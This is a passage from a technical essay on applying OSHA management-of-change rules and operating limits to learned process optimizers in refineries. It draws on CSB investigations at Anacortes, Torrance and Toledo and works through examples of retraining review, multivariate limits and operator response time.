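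Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. If the change makes the technical file or the operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. A modification significant enough to alter the technical file also needs a pre-startup safety review, which confirms that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and operators have finished their training.

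OSHA said in archived guidance that an employer must follow the management of change procedure whether or not the change turns out to affect safety. This is sensible because the employer relies partly on the review to find out whether it does.

The review can be fairly light. OSHA's current enforcement directive took effect in January 2024, and *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (Keith, 2024) adopted it for Alaska. Under the directive, an employer that modifies a facility must evaluate the effect on safety and health but does not need a new process hazard analysis. That analysis is due for an update only every five years, so a change could be in service for almost that long before a hazard analysis team looked at it.

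Replacement in kind is exempt from review. In the directive's example, a new gasket that meets the original specification needs no review, but one of a different material, composition, shape, size or design does. The employer does not have to keep a management of change record to prove that a replacement was in kind, so whoever classifies the job may also be deciding whether anyone else looks at it.

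The exemption assumes that two parts with the same specification behave alike, but a learned optimizer may depend on how the old part actually behaved. Suppose a worn valve gives only 3% more flow for a signal that should give 5% more. An optimizer that moves the valve directly, like the one at ENEOS, will have learned to send larger signals. When maintenance staff fit a new valve of the same specification, each signal changes the flow by two-thirds more than it did in the training data. The optimizer's model is then out of date, but the exemption means nobody has to review the replacement.

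### Deviations without new hardware

In August 2001, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published *Management of Change*, a bulletin on two accidents from 1998 in which crews had improvised a response to an unusual situation. It first describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A storm cut the power and stopped the steam supply while a coking drum, a tall vessel in which heavy oil turns into solid coke, was about 7% full. By the time steam returned about 12 hours later, oil had begun to solidify in the inlet pipe, and the operators could not inject steam by the normal route. They left the drum to cool overnight. The next morning part of it felt cool, and sensors on its outside read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum.

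The supervisor and operators decided they could safely open the drum after injecting some steam, but only the material next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to turn oil into vapour. When the drum opened, the vapour burst into flames and killed six people. A heat transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer was at the meeting. The refinery also had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, although its investigators had recommended one after a similar event in 1996.

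The other accident was at CONDEA Vista's detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore, where a change of catalyst had left sludge in a reactor. A chemist and an engineer planned to dissolve the sludge with water. A shift supervisor suggested also using a short burst of steam, but wrote only a one-line instruction. The night shift injected steam continuously, and the reactor exploded within minutes, injuring four people and causing about $13 million in damage.

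Both crews had time to investigate further. The CSB concluded that management of change should cover abnormal situations and deviations from standard operating conditions, as well as new equipment. It advised companies to define limits for process variables so that staff can recognise when a deviation needs review, and to have someone at a suitable level approve the deviation. Many companies call this approval a variance. A variance has to fit the situation, but the Torrance refinery reused an old one before its 2015 explosion.

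A temperature limit would not have prompted a review at Anacortes, because the readings were low. The warning sign was that the drum was in a state no written procedure covered. An optimizer can move a unit into an unfamiliar state without anyone planning it, so a plant could also require a review whenever the optimizer takes the unit outside the conditions covered by the plant's procedures and the optimizer's training data.

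### Setpoints inside approved limits

Moving a setpoint within approved limits during ordinary running is usually considered operation, not change. Otherwise, a board operator would have to file paperwork to raise a temperature by one degree. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, an appendix to the rule, supports this view, stating that operators need flexibility within the established parameters and that any operation outside them needs review and approval under a written procedure.

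However, OSHA also lists new production rates and "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among the changes that need managing. The two passages are compatible if a single move counts as operation and a lasting decision to run the unit differently counts as a change. When people choose the setpoints, such a decision often begins with an engineer's proposal, which the employer can review. An optimizer can change how the unit runs through a series of small moves, without anyone proposing the result. If it raises the temperature of the imaginary reactor by 0.5 °C every other day, the reactor goes from 350 to 368 °C in 72 days, and every step is inside the operating limit of 370 °C.

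Operators also tend to use only part of what the limits allow. If they keep each of ten variables within the middle half of its range, they use this share of the permitted combinations:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

Many of the other combinations are physically impossible or unprofitable, but the optimizer can search the rest. It could stay inside every limit while running the plant in ways that no crew has tried. The appendix is nonbinding guidance, so an employer could defend treating all of this as normal operation. A more cautious employer would record the conditions that the last hazard analysis assumed and start a review if the monthly averages moved too far from them.

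### OSHA's guidance on control software

OSHA has written little about control software, but most of what it has written suggests that software changes should be reviewed. The appendix counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a training document on OSHA's website, lists computerized systems along with process conditions and limits. The 2024 directive treats the basic process control system as covered equipment, which the employer must inspect and maintain.

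In a letter to a Texas engineering firm, OSHA (1992) expected employers to put loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control and interlock systems in the technical file. According to the appendix, operating instructions also need to describe the software's logic, since operators may not be able to see it. A flow chart cannot describe a neural network's logic, but an employer could still record what the optimizer measures and can adjust, its objective, its bounds, its training data, and what happens when it switches off. Once that description is in the technical file, paragraph (l) requires the employer to update it whenever a change makes it wrong.

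None of this guidance mentions retraining, and the directive's nine questions on management of change do not mention software or setpoints. How the rule applies to an optimizer therefore depends on the rule's general wording and on comparisons with older kinds of change.

### Five changes to an optimizer

Installing an optimizer for the first time is clearly a change. It introduces new control technology, alters the operators' tasks and makes the existing description of the control system outdated. The optimizer is not a replacement in kind, even if it takes over from a conventional controller, because the old controller's specification does not describe a learned policy. A reviewer could work through the five matters in paragraph (l) as follows.

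| Matter to consider | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Do the bounds match the current limits tables? Does the predicted effect of each move make physical sense? |
| Safety and health | What does the optimizer do when a sensor sticks or the feed suddenly drops? |
| Operating procedures | Are there written steps for switching it off and running the unit by hand? |
| Time period | When does the advice-only trial end, and when is the next review? |
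| Authorization | Who may widen a bound, alter the objective or install a new version? |

If the employer also plans to run the unit with fewer operators, the staffing cut needs a review. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009) addresses how paragraph (l) applies to changes in organization and staffing, and the 2024 directive covers changes in staff numbers and experience. The review must ensure that the smaller crew can keep the process safe in normal production and in an emergency.

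Whether widening a bound needs review depends on which bound it is. In the reactor, operators may set their own temperature limit anywhere up to a ceiling of 368 °C, so moving it from 363 to 365 °C is normal operation and needs no review. Raising the operating limit from 370 to 375 °C does need review because it changes the operating procedures, as does raising the safe limit of 385 °C, which changes the technical file. The 368 °C ceiling is less clear, because it may appear only in the optimizer's settings. Raising it to 370 °C would leave every official limit unchanged, but the optimizer could then hold the reactor at the operating limit, where any overshoot would cross it. An employer can remove the doubt by recording the ceiling in the technical file, so that raising it would need review. A reviewer could then ask why the engineers chose 368 °C and how far the temperature has overshot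 in past disturbances.

A new economic objective can move the plant a long way without touching any bound. Suppose the optimizer subtracts the cost of catalyst ageing from the value of the product, and settles at 352 °C. Managers then decide to replace the catalyst early, so they remove that cost from the objective, and the optimizer moves the reactor to 368 °C. If the quench fails and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, the crew have much less time before the safe limit:

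at 352 °C: (385 − 352) / 2 = 16.5 minutes

at 368 °C: (385 − 368) / 2 = 8.5 minutes

This is a change in operating conditions to improve yield, so the employer should review it. The original review can cover routine price updates within a stated range. A price far outside that range could move the plant as much as a new objective would, so it should also prompt a review. The reviewer can run the old and new objectives on the past year's data and compare where each variable settles. If throughput rises, OSHA's archived guidance suggests asking whether the hazard analysis team has considered how the extra flow would affect the relief system.

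Periodic retraining is harder to classify, but on balance the rule's text favours review unless the specification describes the optimizer's behaviour closely enough for engineers to test it. Engineers fit the model to newer data and put it into service with the same inputs, outputs, objective and bounds, so an employer could argue that the new version meets the old specification and is a replacement in kind. But a gasket's specification covers its material, shape and size, which largely determine how it behaves, while an optimizer's specification may leave its behaviour open. Engineers also usually retrain an optimizer to change how it behaves. New weights resemble a computer program revision too, though the employer could reply that they are data and the program is unchanged.

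They can test it by running the old and new versions on the same stored plant data. The largest differences matter more than the average. Suppose the two versions choose temperatures 0.3 °C apart in 1,980 of 2,000 stored situations, and 8 °C apart in the other 20:

average difference = (1,980 × 0.3 + 20 × 8) / 2,000 ≈ 0.38 °C

If the quench flow was low in all 20 of those situations, the new version may be running the reactor hotter when extra heat is most dangerous, even though the average looks harmless.

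Engineers can also test the new version on simulated disturbances. To be 95% confident that it breaks a limit in fewer than one disturbance in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a violation, because a version that failed once in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to the kinds of disturbance simulated, and only if the simulation is accurate.

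Continuous adaptation fits paragraph (l) worst. The employer must consider a change's technical basis and safety effects before making it, but nobody knows what an update will be until the software has made it. Some of these optimizers also try unfamiliar moves to learn from them, and the appendix lists "experimentation" as a source of changes in technology. Read literally, the rule would require a review of every update, which would have meant one a day for the cooling-plant optimizer that Luo and colleagues tested.

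The employer could instead treat the learning method as the change, and review in advance how far it may alter the policy. A reviewer could check which data the software learns from, which tests each update must pass, and whether the plant can quickly restore an earlier version. Engineers should measure total drift from the approved version, because a limit of 0.5 °C on each daily update would still allow the setpoint to move 15 °C in a month.

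### Testing updates before they go live

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that models can lose accuracy when they receive data unlike their training data, which can happen after a change to the production process. A plant that follows this advice would ask, in every review of new equipment, whether its optimizers need retraining. Nobody would have to ask this about the new valve described earlier, because it doesn't require a review.

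CISA recommends that owners test AI first on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Owners should keep updating models with new data, but validate them in simulation before putting them into service. CISA also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, keeping a known good state to restore, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

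CISA suggests putting recommendations from advisory AI through the plant's existing change management process. It urges more caution with AI that acts directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop. This caution applies to optimizers that write setpoints every few minutes without waiting for approval.

The guidance does not specify which updates need a formal review or what counts as passing a test. A validation team can show that a new version predicts the plant well and stays within its bounds. Management of change also involves people from operations and safety, who may know that the crew could not cope with how the new version would run the unit.

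### Approving future versions in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices whose software learns from data. It lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their initial application. Once the FDA authorizes the planned changes, the manufacturer can make them without applying again, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

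According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan contains the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

A plan for the reactor could allow engineers to retrain the optimizer each month on the latest year of data, with the same inputs, objective and bounds. A new version would have to choose temperatures within 2 °C of the approved version's in every stored situation, and complete 3,000 simulated disturbances without breaking a limit. It would then advise operators for a week before taking control. The impact assessment would describe how a bad version could harm the plant and how operators would notice. Any version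 that failed a test, and any new input, objective or bound, would need a full review.

Paragraph (l) seems to allow this. The employer would have considered all five matters before the first retraining, and each later version would stay within what the reviewers had approved. For changes with minor, well-understood effects, OSHA suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough, and the plan's tests could serve as that checklist. But OSHA has not endorsed such plans for optimizers, so an employer using one would be relying on its own interpretation.

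The plant version would also have weaker outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorizing it, but a plant would approve its own, and OSHA might not see it until an inspection or an accident. Changes to the equipment around the optimizer, such as a new heat exchanger, could also make the stored situations unrepresentative, so the plant would need to check after each such change whether the plan was still valid.

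### The cost of reviewing every retraining

Plant managers could object that reviewing every retraining is unworkable. Suppose a refinery retrains ten optimizers every month and each review takes 20 hours of staff time. The 120 reviews would take 2,400 hours a year, which is more than one engineer works in a year. If the optimizers were retrained daily, the reviews would take 73,000 hours. Managers would probably retrain less often, leaving the optimizers with outdated models, or approve new versions without reading the results. Either could be worse for safety than a lighter review.

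This is a good argument against a full review every time, but paragraph (l) does not require one. With a change plan, suppose 100 of the 120 new versions pass every test and need an hour each for the checklist, while the other 20 get a full review:

100 × 1 + 20 × 20 = 500 hours a year

The company also chooses how often to retrain. A unit whose catalyst ages over two years may gain little from nightly updates. If the staff have no time to check a new version, they can keep using the old one while it still predicts the plant well, and switch the optimizer off when it no longer does.

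Looser tests send fewer new versions to full review, and the team that wants a version in service may also write the tests. Relaxing the permitted difference from 2 °C to 4 °C could eliminate most full reviews without making any version safer. A change to the tests should therefore get a full review, as a change to the reactor's trip point would.

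## Can a plant be inside every limit and still be in danger?

Limits never cover quite everything that can go wrong, so a plant can be in danger even when every change is reviewed and every bound is enforced. A limit may be set on the wrong variable or at the wrong value, and a unit may enter a mode of operation that has no limits. Two variables can be dangerous together at values that are safe separately, and a variable can do damage by moving too quickly between two safe values.

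### Torrance: a minimum on the wrong variable

On 18 February 2015, an explosion wrecked the electrostatic precipitator, a pollution control device, at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. It was part of a fluid catalytic cracker, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes the process. In the reactor, the catalyst cracks the oil and becomes coated with coke. The coated catalyst then drops through a slide valve into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the coke. The cracked vapour goes to a distillation tower, the main column. Exhaust gas from the regenerator drives a turbine called the expander, then passes through the precipitator, which collects dust on charged plates that spark in normal use.

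Oil vapour from the reactor side must therefore not reach the precipitator. On 16 February, the expander vibrated so badly that the control system put the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The feed stopped, the slide valves closed and steam flowed into the reactor, but hydrocarbons remained in the main column and the precipitator stayed on. The regenerator was no longer hot enough to burn any vapour that leaked into it.

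ExxonMobil relied on two barriers in this mode. Catalyst was supposed to pile up on the closed slide valve and form a plug, and the steam was supposed to keep the reactor at higher pressure than the main column so that nothing could flow back. The refinery had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. It had set no safe operating limits for the mode and no conditions that required a full shutdown. The CSB considers Safe Park a temporary operation, for which OSHA's rule requires written procedures. California's regulator later cited the company for the omission and proposed a penalty of $7,200.

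The catalyst plug never formed because abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve over six years. ExxonMobil's analysis of the valve's wear had assumed four to five years between overhauls. The refinery had tested whether the valve moved but not whether it sealed.

When the expander would not restart, managers wanted to send someone inside to inspect it. The piping made it impossible to isolate the expander as the refinery's rules required, but staff had written a variance for the same problem in 2012. The variance required a closed slide valve and at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour to the reactor, a figure nobody had calculated. The engineers who developed it had discussed the need for a layer of catalyst on the valve, but the document required only that the valve be closed. In 2015, one manager took the old variance to five others individually for approval,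 and none of them checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

The valve was worn, and a heat exchanger was also leaking naphtha, a light liquid similar to gasoline, into the main column. The naphtha vaporized and raised the column's pressure to about twice its 2012 level.

On the morning of the 18th, steam was escaping from a joint that workers had opened near the expander. The steam could only have come through the slide valve, and one manager wrote in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" Managers decided to carry on, and a supervisor had the steam turned down so that the workers could reach the joint. An operator later told investigators about questioning the 2,000-pound minimum ("Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?") and being told that the engineers had looked at it.

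The total steam to the reactor fell from about 45,000 to 18,000 pounds an hour, still nine times the minimum. But the pressure in the reactor was now too low to hold back the vapour in the main column, so the vapour flowed through the reactor and the worn valve toward the precipitator. A supervisor's personal gas monitor went off at 8:07, but work continued. By about 8:40 several monitors had gone off. Staff began to evacuate the area and turned the steam up again, but it was too late, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries from fleeing, though *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*, a CSB web summary, counts two minor injuries. A large piece of debris landed next to tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic.

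What mattered was a difference between two pressures:

reactor pressure − main column pressure ≥ a safe margin

Steam flow was only an indirect guide to this difference, and the plant's sensors could not show it accurately, so even an operator who understood the danger could not have read it on the screen. The CSB argues that ExxonMobil should have measured the difference and shut the unit down if it fell too low. Investigators concede that a typical hazard analysis could have missed the naphtha leak as a way to pressurize the column, but a limit on the difference would have worked regardless of what raised the pressure.

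The plant's data, by contrast, did show that the catalyst plug was missing. In 2012, the pressure drop across the slide valve was about 5 psi larger than the pressure difference between the two vessels, because catalyst was pressing down on the valve. In 2015, the two figures matched. Nobody was monitoring them because no procedure required it.

ExxonMobil has since written standby procedures for its catalytic crackers, which the CSB accepted as adequate (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2021). In April 2018, a catalytic cracker exploded during a maintenance shutdown at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. The explosion injured 36 workers and did about $550 million of damage (Jasi, *CSB identifies six key safety issues that led to 2018 Superior refinery*). The CSB (2023) found that the refinery had relied only on its slide valves, with no steam barrier in the reactor. This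 time air leaked into the hydrocarbon side. A summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers lists poor measurement of the pressure differences between connected vessels among the root causes.

### Anacortes: an accepted limit in the wrong place

Five years before Torrance, seven workers died at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, the town where the 1998 coking-drum fire happened. On 2 April 2010, they were bringing a bank of heat exchangers back into service after cleaning when an exchanger in the neighbouring bank burst. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 °F escaped and ignited.

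The exchanger had cracked because of high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hydrogen atoms enter hot steel and react with its carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal until it cracks. To avoid this, engineers use Nelson curves, which API publishes in its Recommended Practice 941. Each curve plots temperature against the partial pressure of hydrogen (the hydrogen's share of the total pressure) for one type of steel. Engineers regarded steel as safe from attack below its curve.

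The CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) estimates, using a computer model, that all the damaged areas of the exchanger had operated below the curve for carbon steel, one of them by as much as 120 °F. The temperatures had to be estimated because Tesoro had no thermometers between the exchangers in each bank. By the same model, the hottest section had sometimes been above the curve, which should have prompted an inspection, but that section had a stainless steel lining and showed no damage.

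The curve rested on weak evidence. George Nelson drew the first version in 1949 from refiners' experience, and nobody could find the original data after his death. API has revised the curves using failures that companies choose to report, and the reports often give a single hydrogen pressure for the equipment's whole life. Tesoro never formally reported its own failures. The curves also don't account for the stress in the metal or how long it has been in service.

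Tesoro and the previous owner, Shell, had reviewed the unit several times without finding the problem. Their hazard analysis teams worked from a list of assumptions, including that engineers had chosen the right materials. Corrosion specialists compared the curve with the exchangers' design temperatures rather than their operating temperatures. State inspectors audited the unit a year before the rupture and found no violation they could cite concerning the exchanger.

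In 2016, API added a lower curve for carbon steel with welds that had not been heat-treated, like those where this exchanger broke. A CSB safety alert from that year reports that the new curve is below 13 newly reported failures but still permits some of the conditions that the model had linked to the damage at Anacortes. The CSB marked API's response to its recommendation as unacceptable.

The next edition of the Nelson curves will account for time in service. Sutton writes in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves* that the current curves correspond to roughly 20 years of service for steel of average quality. Tesoro's exchanger was nearly 40 years old. Sutton works for a consultancy that helped develop the new curves and sells assessments based on them. If the 20-year figure is right, an exchanger could run at one temperature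 for its whole life and gradually become dangerous without ever crossing the published curve.

An optimizer that always kept the plant within the old curve would not have prevented this accident. A lower curve would be better, but the CSB prefers a remedy that does not require knowing exactly where the curve belongs. It advises refiners to replace carbon steel with more resistant alloys wherever equipment runs above 400 °F with more than 50 psi of hydrogen.

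### Safe values in unsafe combinations

A limits table normally treats each variable separately, but variables in a plant tend to move together. For example, a heater might normally receive 500 barrels of oil an hour and burn 50 gigajoules of fuel an hour. When more oil comes in, the controller burns more fuel. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.9, where 1 means that they always move in exact proportion. The standard deviation, or typical variation around the average, is 20 barrels an hour for the oil and 2 gigajoules an hour for the fuel.

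Engineers allow each variable three standard deviations either way, so the feed can range from 440 to 560 barrels and the fuel from 44 to 56 gigajoules. Every row of the table below is inside both limits.

| Feed (barrels/h) | Fuel (GJ/h) | Standard deviations from average | Fuel per barrel | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0, 0 | Normal | 0 |
| 540 | 54 | +2, +2 | Normal | 2.1 |
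| 460 | 54 | −2, +2 | 17% more | 8.9 |
| 540 | 46 | +2, −2 | 15% less | 8.9 |

With 460 barrels and 54 gigajoules, each barrel gets 17% more heat than usual, which could overheat the tubes. The separate limits don't distinguish this from a busy day with 540 barrels and 54 gigajoules, when each barrel gets the usual amount of heat.

The Mahalanobis distance in the last column measures how far a combination is from normal operation, given how the variables usually move together. It counts a step as long if the plant rarely varies in that direction, and as short if it often does. For two variables, engineers can work it out from their sum and their difference, after expressing each variable in standard deviations from its average. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical variation is:

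sum: √(2 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.949

difference: √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.447

The sum varies a lot because feed and fuel rise together, and the difference hardly varies at all. At (+2, +2) the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so the distance is:

4 / 1.949 ≈ 2.1

At (−2, +2) the sum is 0 and the difference is 4:

4 / 0.447 ≈ 8.9

When both results are nonzero, the distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in eight is at least as far from normal as (+2, +2). A reading as far out as (−2, +2) would practically never occur unless something had changed.

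A large distance means that a combination of readings is unusual, but not necessarily dangerous. The last row of the table is just as far from normal as the one above it, but its oil is too cool, which may spoil the product without threatening the tubes. Most plants would also catch the overheating through a separate limit on the heater's outlet temperature, because someone recognised long ago that this combination was dangerous. Dangerous combinations that nobody has recognised are harder to catch. A unit with 30 variables has 435 pairs to consider, as well as combinations of three or more.

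Torrance was another such case. During the work in 2012, steam entered the pipe at the bottom of the reactor at about 7,000 pounds an hour, slightly less than the 7,500 on the day of the explosion. The lower flow did no harm then, when the valve held its catalyst and the main column was at about 4 psig. The CSB could not tell from the data whether the steam alone would have held back the vapour in 2012, or whether the catalyst had made up for too little steam. A single minimum for steam would have been right for both occasions only if engineers had set it high enough for the worse one.

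### Rapid changes and short upsets

Some equipment can tolerate either of two temperatures but not a quick change between them. Gas plants often use brazed aluminium heat exchangers, which are solid blocks made of many thin metal sheets. When one part of a block warms faster than the rest, it expands and pulls on its neighbours, and repeated pulling causes cracks. Gas Processing News' *Safely design brazed aluminum heat exchangers to avoid thermal shock* (2020) gives a limit of 2 °C a minute or 60 °C an hour, and less than 1 °C a minute if the changes recur. Manufacturers generally tolerate up to 5 °C a minute in rare events such as an emergency release of pressure. Inspectioneering's *Brazed Aluminum Heat Exchangers Operation and Maintenance for Asset Integrity* (2025) adds a limit on the combination of stream temperatures, which should differ by no more than 28 °C at any point in the exchanger.

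Some operators do not follow the rate limits strictly, according to Gas Processing News. In June 2016, an exchanger of this type failed at Enterprise Products' gas plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, causing fires and explosions. The CSB concluded that the probable cause was thermal fatigue, which is cracking from repeated heating and cooling.

An optimizer can add to this fatigue without coming near a high or low limit. Suppose operators change an exchanger's temperature by 10 °C once a shift, or about 1,100 times a year. If an optimizer moved the temperature up and back by the same amount every half hour because doing so was profitable, the metal would go through 17,520 cycles a year. If each move takes five minutes, the rate is 2 °C a minute, which is acceptable for an occasional change but too fast for a recurring one. The optimizer would need a limit on the rate and a count of the cycles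 as well as a temperature range.

Fast changes are also more dangerous in equipment that is already weak. In the three minutes before the rupture at Anacortes, the temperature at the outlet of the exchanger bank rose by about 75 °F but stayed below the design temperature of 650 °F. The three previous start-ups had included similar rises. The CSB judged that the rise probably explains why the cracked exchanger burst when it did, but not why it had cracked.

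Short upsets can also disappear in daily averages. Twenty minutes at 1,050 K would use up the year's allowance for the furnace tubes in the earlier examples. But if the tubes spent the rest of that day at 900 K, their daily average would be 902 K, below their limit of 910 K. RP 584 also leaves some damage from brief upsets outside its scope, so a plant may have no window for it.

### Does optimization seek out the gaps?

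People ran into the gaps in the limits at Torrance and Anacortes without a learned optimizer, so these accidents are not evidence that such software is more dangerous. The case against optimizers is that they search for the most profitable point their bounds allow, and that point can be unsafe if no limit rules it out.

Suppose an optimizer had controlled the steam at Torrance, with the variance's minimum of 2,000 pounds an hour as its lower limit. The crew stopped reducing the steam at 18,000 because that was low enough for the job. The optimizer might have continued down to 2,000, because steam costs money and saving it is one of the main benefits that companies report from learned control. Few plants would let an optimizer run a unit in standby, but they have similar minimums for cooling water, purge gas and quench in normal running, and some of those may have just as little basis.

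According to the CSB, API similarly warns in its technical report on the Nelson curves that they have become less conservative as refiners push equipment toward them for economic reasons. An error of 50 °F in a curve's position hardly mattered when most exchangers ran well below the curve, but it could destroy an exchanger that an optimizer kept 5 °F below it. Conventional optimizers and ambitious managers also create this problem, but a learned optimizer may make it worse because it can find profitable combinations of operating conditions that a linear model would miss.

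How much an optimizer increases the risk depends on whether the dangerous operating points are also profitable. Suppose a unit's limits permit 10,000 operating points, and 100 of them are dangerous for reasons nobody has noticed. If danger and profit are unrelated, the optimizer's choice has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the same as a point picked at random. But running hotter, using less steam and feeding more oil tend to both raise profit and reduce safety margins. If 20 of the dangerous points are among the 100 most profitable, an optimizer that picks one of those 100 has a 20% chance of picking a dangerous one.

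Operators who stay with familiar settings have an advantage, because years of running without a fire are evidence that those settings do not cause fires quickly, though they are poor evidence about slow damage. The exchanger at Anacortes cracked over years of ordinary operation, and an optimizer that had moved the unit to cooler, less familiar settings might have prolonged the exchanger's life.

Engineers can close some of the gaps with constraints on several variables at once. For the heater, they could limit the fuel to 0.11 gigajoules per barrel, which would allow 54 gigajoules at 540 barrels but not at 460. Where nobody knows which combinations are dangerous, they could cap the Mahalanobis distance at, say, 4 and have someone review any point beyond it before the optimizer can move there. The optimizer would lose some safe, profitable points, and engineers would have to recalculate the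 distance after a change of catalyst or feed.

A cap on distance would not have prevented either refinery accident, though. The exchanger at Anacortes was running much as it always had, so its distance from normal would have been small. At Torrance, any standby state would have looked abnormal compared with ordinary running, and one earlier standby, in 2012, would have been far too little data to define a normal standby. The useful constraint at Torrance was the pressure difference, which engineers could have worked out from the purpose of the steam. The CSB suggests letting the control system adjust the steam automatically to maintain that pressure difference. Automation that controlled this variable might have protected the unit better than the crew could.

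Finding the right variable is a job for hazard reviews, and an optimizer can help. Before it goes into service, engineers can run it on a simulation with a range of prices and feeds and list the operating points it selects. The hazard analysis team can then consider what would happen at each point if a pump stopped or a valve leaked, rather than reviewing only the conditions the crew is used to. Tesoro made a related improvement after its accident. Since 2012, its hazard analysis teams have been free to challenge any assumption, including the one about materials.

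Such a review can reveal only dangers that the team knows about or the simulation includes. ExxonMobil had recognised that the heat exchanger at Torrance might leak naphtha, but recorded only a minor financial consequence. A simulation built on that analysis would have shown the leak as a small loss of money.

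## Do the limits ensure that people could take the plant back?

Hazard analysis teams often list a person as the safeguard against a danger they find. Critical integrity limits and the corrective steps in operating procedures also depend on people. These measures all assume that the crew can notice a problem, understand it and act in time, but the plant is not required to stay within conditions where the crew can do so.

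### How alarms and risk studies count on the operator

Many plants design their alarms using ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, or its international counterpart, IEC 62682. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of plant owners, is also common. Alarms designed to any of the three are meant to leave the operator enough time to respond.

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) divides the operator's task into detecting the alarm, diagnosing the cause and responding. It also covers refresher training, the factors that affect how well people perform, and the allowable response time, which is how long the operator has to prevent the consequence. If an alarm sounds ten minutes before an overflow, a crew that needs twelve minutes cannot prevent it. Engineers can then make the alarm sound earlier or add an automatic trip. But the standard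 applies to alarm systems, so it does not stop a plant from running at a point where its crew would respond too slowly.

Many companies also count the operator's response in a layer of protection analysis, which estimates how often a chain of failures would end in an accident. Suppose a drum would overfill once in ten years if nobody intervened, and the team assumes that operators fail to respond in time to one alarm in ten:

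0.1 per year × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

That is one overflow in a hundred years. But if the operators never have enough time to respond, they add no protection, and the true rate is still one in ten years.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), BP's internal guidance on overfilling vessels allowed a team to count the operator's response only if the operator would have enough time to respond. A team can apply this condition only to the levels and flows it considers during the study. If an optimizer later moves to a higher level or a faster flow within the limits, nobody has to check whether the operator would still have enough time unless the plant treats the move as a change.

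Training requirements don't close this gap. OSHA's rule requires refresher training at least every three years, and employers must confirm that operators understood it. An operator can understand the training and still be too slow to take over under the conditions an optimizer has chosen at the time.

### A drum with nine minutes or two

Take a drum that holds 40 m³ and has a critical level of 90%. Liquid flows in steadily, and a pump removes it at the same rate until the pump fails. The time left is then:

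time = (90% − starting level) × 40 m³ / inflow

If the drum is at 50% and the inflow is 100 m³ an hour, there is room for another 16 m³:

16 / 100 = 0.16 hours = 9.6 minutes

At 75% and 160 m³ an hour, there is room for only 6 m³:

6 / 160 = 0.0375 hours = 2.25 minutes

Suppose the plant allows levels from 30 to 80% and flows up to 180 m³ an hour, so both states are within the limits. The crew needs eight minutes: one to notice the problem, five to find the cause and two to start the spare pump. They could prevent an overflow only in the first state.

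| Level | Inflow (m³/h) | Time to 90% | Can a crew that needs 8 minutes recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| 50% | 160 | 6 minutes | No |
| 75% | 100 | 3.6 minutes | No |
| 75% | 160 | 2.25 minutes | No |

Either change alone is enough to prevent recovery, and an optimizer could make both for their operational benefits. A faster flow means more product, and a fuller drum keeps downstream units supplied when the inflow dips.

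Even the 9.6 minutes depends on the crew learning at once that the pump has failed. If they get no warning until a level alarm sounds at 80%, they have only 2.4 minutes in the best of the four states. As with the imaginary reactor, the crew may also become slower after years with an optimizer, and if they need 13 minutes, they cannot recover from any of the four states.

Many real drums give operators no more time than this. According to API guidance on level instruments cited by the CSB, designers usually allow for five to ten minutes' worth of liquid across the gauge's range. The normal level is in the middle of the gauge, which leaves two and a half to five minutes before the level goes out of range.

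### The fire at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage. The CSB traced it to a series of upsets that had begun the previous evening.

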